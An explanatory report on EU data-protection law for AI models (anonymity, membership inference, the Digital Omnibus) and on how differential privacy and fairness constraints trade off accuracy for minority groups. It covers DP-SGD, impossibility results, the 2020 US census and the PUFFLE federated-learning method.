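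Domingo-Ferrer argues that EU rules exaggerate the danger by treating releasing a model as comparable to releasing its training data. Suppose Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in the data. If she finds a record that matches his age, job and postcode, it may belong to someone else, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. She could be certain only if the data included the whole population, in which case she would already expect him to be in it. To learn his income, she would also need everyone who matches his description to have a similar income.

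Another review that Domingo-Ferrer co-wrote sets four conditions for a membership attack to be worrying. The model must not be overfitted (which would make it easy to attack), and its accuracy must be competitive. The attack must give reliable results with reasonable effort. None of the attacks in the review met all four conditions.

Rebuilding entire records is harder still. If a loan record has ten fields with 100 possible values each, there are 10^20 combinations, too many to test one by one. An attacker who produces a plausible record also can't be sure it is real. Some attacks can recover records from the updates that clients send during federated training, but someone who has only the finished model doesn't have the updates these attacks need.

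The argument about certainty is weaker in law than in statistics, because under the EDPB's draft an inference can count even if the attacker isn't certain of it, as long as it is reliable enough for someone to treat Maria differently. The number of combinations is also less reassuring if the attacker is her former husband, who might know nine of the ten fields and need to test only 100 values for the last.

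The strongest evidence against Domingo-Ferrer's conclusion comes from a study he cites, which found that membership attacks on pre-trained language models barely beat guessing but that fine-tuned models were far more vulnerable. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, which is probably how a bank would adapt one to its customers' letters. The EDPB also cites research on extracting training data from language models already in commercial use.

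Cost is also becoming less of an obstacle for attackers. In its 2026 draft, the EDPB says most documented identification techniques run on ordinary hardware, and it expects AI agents to make them cheaper. This reasoning applies most clearly to data sets with individual records, but agents could also help an attacker train shadow models or gather facts about Maria. A bank can't recall a published model when better attacks appear, so it has to allow for future attackers.

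Domingo-Ferrer is probably right about a simple credit model trained on a sample of borrowers, where heavy noise could reduce accuracy more than the risk justifies. The argument is much less convincing for a large language model fine-tuned on private letters.

Erasing someone's data from a model can also create a new risk. If Maria asks the bank to remove her record and the bank publishes an updated model, an attacker can compare the two versions. Domingo-Ferrer describes an attack that estimated deleted records from the differences between versions of simple models, but points out that a real attacker would have no original record to check the estimate against.

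### The pending changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would have changed the definition of personal data. Data would have counted as personal only if the organisation holding them could identify someone, much as in the SRB ruling. EAIF (2026), which supported the change, called the issue one of the most consequential causes of "overcompliance in European AI development". The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

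The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the current definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the EDPB would give technical and legal advice on applying pseudonymisation and anonymisation consistently. That role would make the EDPB's interpretation of "insignificant" more important. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), written in June by supporters of the new definition, had already criticised the Council's draft for offering less reform and a stronger EDPB.

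The Council accepted a new article on AI. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. This reversed the member states' April draft, which had rejected such a clause, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

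Many developers already rely on legitimate interest, but its use for AI training is legally disputed. The article would give them more certainty. Irish minister Thomas Byrne, whose government chaired the negotiations, argued that the package would reduce compliance costs and help European companies compete.

Privacy groups object strongly. In *AI* (2026), noyb, the group led by Max Schrems, calls the article a "digital expropriation" that would put AI companies' profits above people's rights. It expects large American companies to benefit most, because they have collected far more data than European ones. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, which discusses an earlier draft, warns of a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. A coalition appealed to legislators on 19 November not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un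 appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

The new article's effect would depend on whether companies still had to weigh their interests against people's rights. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, a company that relies on legitimate interest must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data, and check that people's rights do not outweigh that interest. noyb believes companies would automatically pass the last check under the new article. Rudl reports that the ordinary GDPR provision on legitimate interest would remain the legal basis, and that people could still object.

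The European Parliament has not yet taken a position. Its political groups were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026). Rudl expects a decision in February 2027, after which the Parliament and the Council must negotiate a final text.

If the Council's version became law, the test for anonymity would stay the same, but failing it might matter less. A bank whose model contained personal data could rely on the new article to keep using the model. The bank would still have to deal with borrowers who object, and removing one person's influence from a finished model may require retraining it.

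## Experiments on differential privacy and accuracy for minority groups

A bank that wants its credit model to count as anonymous has good reason to train it with differential privacy, which usually makes the model less accurate. If creditworthy people in a minority bear most of that loss of accuracy, the bank has met its privacy duty in a way that compromises its fairness duty. Since 2019, researchers have studied how often this happens, and their results differ partly because they measured different things.

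### How DP-SGD works

In ordinary training, a computer adjusts a model's parameters thousands of times, each time using a small batch of records. DP-SGD adds two operations, clipping and noise. Each step goes like this:

1. The computer picks a batch of records at random, for example 256 of them.
2. For each record, it calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a change in each parameter would affect the error on that record.
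3. It measures the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers). If the length exceeds a fixed bound S, it shrinks the whole gradient to length S.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of z · S, where the engineer chooses z.
5. It divides the result by the batch size and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

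If θ stands for the parameters, g_i for the gradient of record i, b for the batch size and η for the size of the step, the update is

θ_new = θ − (η/b) · [Σ g_i · min(1, S/‖g_i‖) + noise].

DP-SGD adds noise to hide the influence of any single record. It also clips each record's gradient, because noise can hide a record's influence only if that influence has a limit. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De et al., 2023) gives ε ≈ b√T/(zN) as a rough formula for the total privacy loss after T steps on N records, where b is the batch size and z is the noise level. With the same noise, batch size and number of steps, a bank with ten times as many records gets an ε about a tenth as large.

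### Why a small group loses more

Suppose a batch contains 253 records from group A and 3 from group B, and the model has a single parameter. The model fits group A well, so the gradients for group A are small. It fits group B badly, so the gradients for group B are large, and they have the opposite sign. The clipping bound is 1. In the table, a plus sign means raising the parameter would reduce the error.

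| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in the batch | 253 | 3 | 256 |
| Gradient of each record | +0.1 | −10 | |
| Sum without clipping | +25.3 | −30 | −4.7 |
| Sum with clipping | +25.3 | −3 | +22.3 |

Clipping reverses the parameter's movement, which would otherwise help group B, because it shrinks group B's gradients but not group A's, which are already below the bound.

Noise does the most damage to parameters that matter only for group B, such as the weight on a type of income that only its members have. After clipping, the three records can add at most 3 to the total for that parameter. If the total is 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the parameter moves in the wrong direction in about one step in six. A parameter that matters to all 253 records from group A can have a total of up to 253, so the same noise hardly affects it. Noise averages out over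 many steps, but each step uses some of the privacy budget, so the bank cannot simply train for longer.

### The first experiments

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed the effect most clearly with handwritten digits. They cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone, so a batch of 256 contained two or three 8s. Trained normally, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. Trained with DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s.

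Clipping alone and noise alone each gave 93% accuracy on the 8s. Using both reduced accuracy far more because clipping shrank the rare digit's gradients until they were too small to outweigh the noise. Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but raised ε, since training used each record in more steps.

The researchers found the same pattern in tasks closer to real discrimination. A model that classified faces by gender lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones, and a model that classified tweets as positive or negative lost more on African-American English. Both experiments have weaknesses. The face model trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones from a different collection of images. The test set had the same proportions, so it contained only about 83 darker-skinned faces, and an accuracy of 80% on them would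 have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. In the tweet experiment, the researchers sped up training by giving 90% of the tweets an emoji that indicated both the sentiment and the dialect.

A group's size is only one of the factors that affect how much accuracy it loses under differential privacy. In a test on photographs of plants and animals, the private model did well on reptiles although the training data contained relatively few of them. Xu and colleagues found in 2021 that even an over-represented group can lose more accuracy if its data are more complex and produce larger gradients, according to the review of earlier work in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025). A mathematical analysis, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), derives three sources of unequal loss for a simple kind of neural network: differences in the size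 of the groups' features, clipping, and unequal numbers of records. A bank with equal numbers of borrowers from two groups could therefore still serve one of them worse after adding privacy.

### When fairness reduces privacy

A fairness requirement can also reduce privacy. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained ordinary models and models with nearly equalised odds on the same data, then ran membership inference attacks on both. Random guessing would succeed half the time. On law student records, the attack's success rate for the subgroup that the ordinary model served worst rose from 71% to 82% under the fairness constraint.

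The model's accuracy for that subgroup suggests why. It rose from 43% to 54% on the students in the training data, but only from 10.8% to 11.8% on new students. The model had mostly memorised individual students, which reduced their privacy and barely improved accuracy for new students.

Chang and Shokri conclude that fairness reduces privacy most for "unprivileged subgroups", meaning those with the lowest accuracy. In this experiment, that subgroup belonged to the larger racial group and made up 2.7% of the data. It probably consisted of white students who had failed the bar exam. For the corresponding students in the smaller racial group, the attack's success rate rose only from 73% to 75%. The result therefore concerns people for whom a model is inaccurate, who are not always members of a disadvantaged minority.

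The increase in privacy risk also depends on the model and the method. With simpler decision trees, which can memorise less, the attack's success rate for the same subgroup rose only from 56% to 58%. In a test on artificial data, correcting a trained model's predictions made the attack less successful than it was against the ordinary model, but this method equalised error rates largely by reducing another subgroup's accuracy from 85% to 48%.

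Later work partly contradicts these findings. *When Fairness Meets Privacy* (2023) reports that fair models resisted existing membership attacks surprisingly well when they gave only yes-or-no predictions. A new attack succeeded by comparing a fair model's predictions with those of its biased counterpart. If a bank corrects its credit model after an audit, anyone who kept access to the old version could make this comparison.

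Differential privacy would limit memorisation, and stronger protection also seems to spread the remaining risk more evenly. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) finds that differences between groups in privacy risk shrink as protection gets stronger. It also tests a variant of DP-SGD that reduces these differences further but lowers accuracy by about 2% on two sets of images. But a bank that adds noise to stop a fair model from memorising group B's records may lose the accuracy that the fairness constraint was meant to give group B.

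### Whether pretraining and tuning close the gap

Berrada and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, challenged the 2019 findings with much stronger models. They took an image model pretrained on 14 million public images and fine-tuned it with DP-SGD on hospital chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with a condition higher than a random patient without it.

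| Chest X-ray collection | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (224,000 images) | 89.97% | 89.24% | 86.34% |
| MIMIC-CXR (377,000 images) | 81.14% | 79.53% | 76.40% |

In the larger collection, they compared subgroups defined by age, sex and race, and averaged the results over 20 training runs. At ε = 8, the gaps between subgroups and the whole population were not systematically larger than without differential privacy. They suggest that the large gaps in earlier studies came from inaccurate models rather than from privacy itself.

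Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also started from pretrained image models. Berrada and colleagues used larger batches, tuned the noise carefully and had far more private data. They acknowledge that a subgroup may need a minimum size for the result to hold, and that the privacy guarantee covers the X-rays but not the pretraining pictures. A bank may also struggle to find public data that help a credit model as much as ordinary photographs help an X-ray model.

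AUC can also fail to reflect the harm that matters in lending. Suppose a private model lowers the score of every applicant in group B by the same amount. Their order within the group stays the same, so the group's AUC does not change, but more of the group's creditworthy applicants fall below the cut-off and the bank refuses them.

Demelius and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure matters. They trained models on six data sets at ε = 5, for tasks that included predicting income, bar exam results and re-arrest. They first used the settings that worked best without privacy, then settings tuned for DP-SGD. De Oliveira and colleagues had argued in 2023 that such tuning could prevent the unequal loss. The table shows the results for settings chosen by overall accuracy. Some measures did not apply to every data set.

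| Gap between groups in | Data sets where DP-SGD widened the gap | Of these, tuning removed the effect in |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 of 6 | 1 |
| Rate of positive predictions | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| Error rates (equalised odds) | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 of 5 | 0 |

Differential privacy reduced overall accuracy in all six data sets, and tuning recovered some of the lost accuracy in each. On the re-arrest data, one private model made the same prediction for everyone. Such a model has no gap between groups in positive predictions, so a bank that checked only that measure could judge it fair without noticing that it was useless.

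Tuning also weakens privacy. The researchers tried up to 384 combinations of settings on a data set, and each trial can leak a little information that the final model's ε does not account for. They cite evidence that the leak is small in practice, but a bank that reports only the final ε overstates its protection.

The 2019 claim holds in a narrower form. DP-SGD often widens the accuracy gap between groups when one group is small or unusual, and tuning does not reliably fix this. A large, well-tuned model with plenty of data for each group may avoid the problem. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee one on another, so a bank has to check the measure that matters for its own decisions.

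There is less evidence on text. Demelius and colleagues report that Hansen and colleagues found unequal losses of accuracy on two text data sets in 2022. A small language model that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained by federated learning was biased towards very common words and performed worse for people with moderately large vocabularies. These models were tiny by current standards, so the results are a poor guide to what would happen if a bank fine-tuned a large language model on its customers' letters.

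### Groups too small to learn from

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn about a group with almost no records, and better training cannot remove that limit. Suppose a model trained without any records from a certain group has a 50% chance of judging a new applicant from that group correctly. With two records from the group and ε = 0.1, that chance can rise to at most 59%. The limit is 93% with 20 records at the same ε, or with two records at ε = 1. It is therefore a serious obstacle only for very small groups or very strong privacy.

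Many data sets contain a long tail of minority groups, each with a few unusual members. In *How unfair is private learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) prove that an algorithm trained on such data cannot be private, accurate overall and accurate for minorities all at once. They also show that accepting lower overall accuracy can give good fairness even under strict privacy. A bank that made that choice would give most of its customers a less accurate model.

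Synthetic data, which Article 4a of the AI Act tells companies to consider before using real sensitive data, can have the same problem. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) finds that the effect of differential privacy depends on the generation method. With one simple generator it made no visible difference, probably because the generator's own errors were larger than those the noise added. Building a separate generator for each group generally reduced the disparity between groups. But under strong privacy, it put the minority at a disadvantage when the groups differed in size.

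### An impossibility proof and its limits

*On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings et al., 2019) showed that privacy and exact fairness can be incompatible even if the algorithm has access to the whole population. Agarwal later found a gap in the proof and replaced it with a simpler one in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*.

The result concerns pure differential privacy, where δ = 0. Suppose an algorithm M satisfies it and always produces a classifier with equal true positive rates, so creditworthy people in both groups have the same chance of approval.

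1. Let h be a classifier that M might produce from a dataset x, and let x′ be a neighbour of x. By definition, P[M(x) = h] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) = h]. The left side is above zero, so the right side must be too, and M might also produce h from x′.
2. Adding and removing one record at a time can turn x into any other dataset. Step 1 applies to every change, so M might produce h from any dataset at all.
3. M always produces a fair classifier, so h must have equal true positive rates on every possible dataset.
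4. Suppose h approves some people and refuses others. Then it must approve someone in one group and refuse someone in the other. (If the two people are in the same group, anyone in the other group gets a different answer from one of them.)
5. Now take a dataset in which all creditworthy applicants in the first group are like the person h approves, and all those in the second group are like the person it refuses. The true positive rates are 100% and 0%, which contradicts step 3.

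So h must treat everyone the same. In the hypothetical year of lending, approving all 1,500 applicants would be the correct decision for the 970 who would repay (65%), while the bank's model was correct for 83% of applicants.

The proof still holds if the law requires only approximate fairness, such as a gap of at most 5 or 20 percentage points, because the gap in step 5 is 100 points. The proof fails only if the algorithm may occasionally produce an unfair classifier. Step 3 then no longer holds, because h can be unfair on some datasets as long as M hardly ever produces it from them.

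"Hardly ever" can mean extremely rarely. Replacing all 1,500 of the bank's records takes 3,000 additions and removals, so at ε = 1 the definition allows the probability of h to fall by a factor of up to e^3000, or about 10^1303. Cummings and colleagues show that an algorithm can be private, useful and approximately fair with high probability. Some tolerance for unequal rates is still necessary, because noise and the limited number of records make exact equality unrealistic.

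Allowing a small δ also breaks the proof, because h can then have a small probability on one dataset and zero probability on its neighbour. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) uses this to explain why two algorithms in *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) can satisfy both differential privacy and equalised odds. Chang and Shokri add that those algorithms protect which group each person belongs to, but not whether they are in the data, and that accuracy drops significantly. DP-SGD also has a δ above zero, so the theorem does not explain the experimental results.

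Exact fairness can make a classifier useless even without privacy. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that translates into lending as follows.

| | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, short credit history | 300 | 135 (45%) |
| Group A, long credit history | 100 | 75 (75%) |
| Group B, short credit history | 200 | 150 (75%) |
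| Group B, long credit history | 200 | 160 (80%) |

Approving all 800 applicants is the correct decision for 520 of them. The most accurate rule is to refuse group A's applicants with short histories. It is correct for 550 applicants, but it turns away 135 of the 210 creditworthy people in group A and none in group B. To equalise the refusal rates for creditworthy people while keeping that rule for group A, the bank would have to turn away about 199 creditworthy people in group B, losing far more correct decisions than the 30 it gained. The most accurate fair rule is therefore to approve everyone. Differential privacy does not cause this conflict between fairness and accuracy.

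### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau added differentially private noise to its 2020 population counts and set the privacy budget and an accuracy target for racial groups together. It chose a privacy budget of ε = 19.61 for the counts that states use to draw voting districts. The target was to estimate the share of the largest racial or ethnic group to within 5 percentage points at least 95% of the time in areas with at least 500 people. Errors can be costly because census counts help to determine how the government distributes federal money, including $665 billion for 132 economic security programmes, according to *The Unintended Effects of Privacy in Decision and Learning* (Fioretto, 2024). Few organisations have published both a privacy budget and an accuracy target, and doing so allowed critics to challenge both. The target covered only the largest group in each area, even though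 noise distorts small counts most. The ε was also so large that the formal privacy guarantee was very weak.

### What unequal losses mean in EU law

In *The unfair side of Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, Calvi, Malgieri and Kotzinos (2024) argue that privacy technologies, which EU policy documents often present as a way to reduce risk, also create risks, and that using them does not prove compliance with the GDPR. European regulators interpret the GDPR's fairness principle to include non-discrimination. If differential privacy raised false refusals mainly in group B, the bank could therefore face a legal problem under the same regulation that led it to add the noise.

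Calvi and colleagues' main practical proposal is for organisations to use the data protection impact assessment to choose a privacy technology and to assess that technology's own effects. Article 35 of the GDPR requires this assessment before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The bank could use it to compare each group's error rates at several values of ε. The assessment has limits, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data and does not always require organisations to consult the people affected.

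Calvi and colleagues suggest that the information a provider gives deployers under the AI Act could include how the provider removed identifying details. They warn that if another company anonymised the data first, the provider may lack the information it needs to look for bias. Article 4a lets a provider collect sensitive data for this purpose, but this does not restore details that another company has deleted.

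Differential privacy can also make individual decisions more arbitrary. Calvi and colleagues cite research showing that private training can produce several models with similar accuracy that give the same person opposite results. An applicant in group B might be approved for a loan under the model from one training run and refused under the model from the next, with the same application and data. Comparing groups' average error rates would not reveal this.

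Under discrimination law, DP-SGD would probably count as a neutral practice, since it clips gradients and adds noise regardless of group. If using it put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, the bank would have to justify it. Protecting borrowers' records is a legitimate aim, but no law requires a particular ε, so the bank could not claim that it had no choice. It would have to explain why better tuning, more data or a slightly larger ε would not have protected borrowers well enough with less harm to the group. The experiments make this harder, because they show that these changes sometimes reduce the accuracy gap and that a bank can find out whether they do only by testing them.

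## PUFFLE: setting privacy and fairness targets in federated training

PUFFLE, a 2024 method by Corbucci and colleagues, lets organisations that train a model together set targets for its privacy and fairness. The user enters a privacy budget (ε and δ) and a target disparity T, the largest demographic parity gap the model should have. With T = 0.05, for example, a bank's approval rates for men and women should differ by at most 5 percentage points. The software then looks for the most accurate model that meets both targets.

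### How each client trains

In each round, the clients that the server has selected repeat the following steps:

1. It picks a random batch of its records and computes the parity gap in the model's predictions.
2. It calculates two gradients for each record, one that would make the model more accurate and one that would narrow the gap.
3. It mixes them with a weight λ between 0 and 1: g = (1 − λ) · g_accuracy + λ · g_fairness.
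4. It clips the mixed gradients, adds noise, and updates the model, as in DP-SGD.
5. It adds noise to the gap, compares the result with T, and adjusts λ.

The adjustment in step 5 also takes earlier batches into account:

Δ = T − (gap + noise)
v_new = m · v_old + Δ
λ_new = λ_old − ρ · v_new, kept between 0 and 1.

Here m sets how much earlier batches count, and ρ sets how strongly λ responds. Suppose T = 0.04, m = 0.5, ρ = 1, λ starts at 0.30 and v at zero, and the noise is negligible. A batch with a gap of 0.14 raises λ to 0.40, and a second with a gap of 0.10 raises it to 0.51. If the third batch has a gap of 0.02, which is below T, λ still rises slightly, to about 0.55, because v still includes contributions from the first two.

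Users can also fix λ for the whole training run, but they cannot tell from a λ of 0.4 how large the final gap will be. The main advantage of the adjustable version is that T is easier to understand.

A weakness of the adjustable version is that small batches exaggerate the gap. Suppose a perfectly fair model approves half of all men and half of all women, and a batch contains 50 of each. Chance alone produces an average gap of about 8 points, and the gap exceeds 4 points in about two-thirds of batches. With T = 0.04, the client would keep raising λ to correct unfairness that doesn't exist, reducing accuracy.

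### What the server learns, and what it costs in privacy

A client whose records all come from men cannot compute the gap in positive prediction rates between men and women. PUFFLE therefore has each client count how many people in each group received a positive prediction and send the counts to the server at the end of the round. The clients send the size of each group only once, at the start. The server adds up these numbers, calculates each group's overall rate, and sends the rates to the next round's clients. If a bank with only male applicants approves 60% of them and learns that the overall rate for women is 45%, it can calculate a gap of 15 points. It can narrow that gap only by approving fewer men, because it has no female applicants.

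Each client adds noise to its own counts so that it doesn't have to trust the server. With 30 clients in a round, the noise in the total is about 5.5 times as large as if a trusted server had added it once. Whether the clients may lawfully share these counts is a separate question.

Each client therefore uses its records in three ways: to train the model, to adjust λ, and to produce the counts. Each use has its own privacy budget, and the total is the sum:

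ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ and δ = δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃.

With a total ε of 5, a bank might allocate 4 to training and 0.5 to each of the other two uses. Getting more reliable information about fairness leaves less for training, unless the bank accepts a higher total ε and therefore weaker privacy.

The stated budget probably overstates the protection. In the main experiment, δ was 0.0008, which is one divided by the number of records held by the smallest client, but it should be well below that. The published algorithm also adds no noise to the accuracy figures that clients send to the server, or to the starting value of λ in each round, which depends on the client's exact gap.

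### The CelebA experiment

Corbucci and colleagues tested PUFFLE mainly on CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 celebrity photographs. The model predicted whether the person was smiling, and the researchers measured the gap between men and women. They divided the photographs among 150 clients and used 50 of those clients only for testing.

The PUFFLE paper made the task harder by removing samples from one gender at half of the clients. According to an appendix, however, these clients lacked only men who were not smiling. That would be a milder test, because the clients could still compare men with women.

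Without privacy or fairness measures, the model was 90.8% accurate and had a gap of about 0.17. Privacy alone, at ε = 5, lowered accuracy to 87.4% and the gap to 0.15. The table shows the results of adding a fairness target at the same ε. The two loss columns come from the paper's summary and the last two columns from its detailed results.

| Target T (cut in gap) | λ | Accuracy loss from baseline | Accuracy loss from private model | Final accuracy | Final gap |
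|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (25%) | Fixed | 6% | 5% | 83.0% | 0.118 |
| 0.12 (25%) | Adjustable | 8% | 6% | 81.5% | 0.103 |
| 0.09 (50%) | Fixed | 13% | 11% | 77.4% | 0.102 |
| 0.09 (50%) | Adjustable | 9% | 7% | 80.7% | 0.085 |
| 0.04 (75%) | Fixed | 11% | 9% | 77.5% | 0.040 |
| 0.04 (75%) | Adjustable | 17% | 15% | 68.3% | 0.040 |

According to the summary, cutting the gap by 75% with adjustable λ reduced accuracy by 17%. The detailed results show a larger drop of 22.5 percentage points, from 90.8% to 68.3%. About half of the people in the photographs are smiling, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

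A stricter fairness target didn't always lower accuracy more. With fixed λ, the model was 77.5% accurate at T = 0.04 but only 63.5% accurate at T = 0.06, a target missing from the summary. The choice of other training settings probably explains much of this, so the table is a poor guide to how much accuracy must be lost to make a model fairer.

The loss of accuracy also depends heavily on the data. The researchers predicted incomes from Dutch census records and from an American survey, using an adjustable λ and a target of 0.06 for the gap between men and women. At the strictest privacy setting for each data set, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 63.3% on the Dutch records but only from 78.2% to 77.1% on the American ones. A bank couldn't have predicted from either result how much accuracy it would lose on its own loans with the same target.

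### A target without a guarantee

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn, but the researchers call the target T "only a desired value", with no guarantee that the gap will stay below it for new people. Across the three data sets, the average gap on the test clients exceeded the target in 10 of the 60 combinations of settings. Most of the misses were small, but a bank that had promised a regulator a gap of at most 6 points would break that promise with a gap of 6.5.

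A newer method comes closer to a guarantee. Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, prove that the gap for new people will, with high probability, exceed the target by no more than a margin that shrinks as the data grow. When one organisation holds all N records, the margin is roughly proportional to

1/√N + 1/(N · ε).

With 10,000 records and ε = 1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.0001, so sampling error matters far more than privacy noise. The formula leaves out constants, so the actual margin could be several times larger. It is also larger when several organisations hold the data. A bank with enough data can allow for the margin by aiming below the gap it will accept.

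The proof assumes that every organisation's customers come from the same population. That would rarely be true of a student lender and a mortgage bank, or of banks in different regions.

The method also sets a different cut-off for each group, which raises a legal problem that PUFFLE may avoid. Suppose 75% of applicants are men, 25% are women, and the ordinary cut-off is a 50% chance of repaying. To narrow the gap, the method might lower the cut-off to 30% for women and raise it to 57% for men. The women's cut-off moves three times as far because the method divides each group's adjustment by that group's share of applicants. A man with a 40% chance of repaying would be refused and a woman with the same chance approved because of their sex, which looks like direct discrimination. PUFFLE uses people's sex during training, but the finished model need not take it as an input.

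### Whether the law supplies T

Corbucci and colleagues write that users can select T "based on current and upcoming AI legislations". They cite a briefing on the proposed AI Act, the UK white paper and the US executive order of October 2023. None of these contains a number that a user could use for T, and neither does the final AI Act.

Older discrimination law doesn't help much either. The EU's Court of Justice has set no threshold, and the American four-fifths rule limits the ratio between selection rates, not the difference. A model that selects 5% of men and 1% of women meets a T of 0.04 but fails the four-fifths rule badly.

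In their experiments, the researchers set T by measuring the baseline gap and reducing it by 10%, 25%, 50%, 65% and 75%, rather than taking T from a law. This is a sensible way to explore the trade-off, but it allows a larger final gap if the original model was more biased. A 50% cut would leave a gap of 20 points if the baseline gap was 40 points, and 2 points if it was 4.

T could still be useful for compliance. Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires providers to set thresholds before testing. A provider could record T as one of these, but would have to justify the value it chose.

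### Fair at each bank, unfair overall

A federated model can have no parity gap at any client and still have a large one overall. Suppose two banks use the same model. Bank A's applicants are mostly well-paid men, and bank B's are mostly low-paid women.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 720 of 900 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0 points |
| Bank B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 0 points |
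| Both banks | 740 of 1,000 (74%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 48 points |

Each bank treats men and women alike, but most women apply to the bank that refuses most people. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023) illustrates it with university departments and shows that, for some fairness measures, the overall gap is at most the local gaps plus a term for how much the clients' data differ. Here the local gaps are zero, so the whole 48-point gap comes from the differences between the banks.

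Approval rates can also be equal overall but unequal at each bank. If bank A approves 80% of 500 men and 20% of 500 women, and bank B does the opposite, the overall rate is 50% for both sexes, although each bank has a gap of 60 points. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2023) proves that neither local nor global fairness implies the other.

PUFFLE reports the overall gap and the average of the clients' own gaps, but its training loop mostly uses the clients' own gaps. A client with records of both sexes measures the gap on its own batches. In the table, each bank would find no gap beyond chance variation, so PUFFLE would do little to correct the 48-point gap that the server could measure.

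A court applying discrimination law would probably look at each bank separately first. A woman whom bank B refused would compare herself with the men who applied there, and bank B refused men just as often as women. If the two banks had 60-point gaps in opposite directions, bank A could hardly defend itself by pointing out that bank B favours women. *LoGoFair* (2025) similarly argues, on practical grounds, that local fairness is indispensable because organisations use the finished model locally.

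The overall gap could still matter legally if one company owned both banks, or if an authority examined the developer of the shared model. It might also lead someone to ask why so few women apply to bank A. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) sets one tolerance for the overall gap and a separate one for each client. Three banks would then have to agree on four tolerances instead of PUFFLE's single T.

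The banks may find it hard to agree, because they do not all gain equally from a shared model. In *Benefits of the Federation?*, Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025) examine when individual clients benefit from joining fair federated training, and stress that the training's objectives need to match the clients' different needs. PUFFLE cannot handle clients that want different values of ε or T.

PUFFLE also can't handle clients with opposite biases, such as half that disadvantage women and half that disadvantage men. Averaging may solve part of this problem by itself. *FADE* (Bendoukha, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2025) finds that opposing biases in the clients' updates can cancel out when the server combines them. For example, if one bank's update adds 0.2 to the weight on a proxy for sex and another's subtracts 0.2, an equal average leaves the weight unchanged. But if the first bank has 60%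 of the data, an average weighted by data size adds 0.04.

### Fairness between banks and fairness between people

Many papers on "fair" federated learning do not concern discrimination. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, searched for works with "federated" and a word such as "fair" or "bias" in the title. In an updated version covering work up to March 2025, they found 231, of which only 48 were specifically about fairness between demographic groups. Others concerned whether the model works equally well for every participant (client fairness), whether every participant gets a chance to train it, or whether rewards match contributions.

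A model that works equally well for every bank can still discriminate at each of them, so client fairness does not guarantee group fairness. Discrimination law protects people with characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin, rather than clients such as small banks, so it concerns group fairness.

Fairness across clients and fairness across demographic groups can overlap when clients serve different populations. Chen and colleagues note that clients often group naturally by attributes such as location, gender and income. If a small bank serves mainly one ethnic minority, a model that works badly for the bank also works badly for that minority.

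In *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, Wasif, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare differential privacy with encryption in simulations with 50 clients, and present the results as relevant to finance under the EU AI Act. Their fairness measures capture how much loss and accuracy vary between clients, which a reader could easily confuse with fairness between demographic groups. A model could do well on these measures and still discriminate by sex or ethnicity.

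To make results more equal, the training method gave more weight to clients with larger errors. A setting, q, controls how much more. If one client's loss is twice another's, its update counts twice as much at q = 1 and 32 times as much at q = 5, before the server rescales the total. Higher values of q generally reduced accuracy and made privacy attacks more successful.

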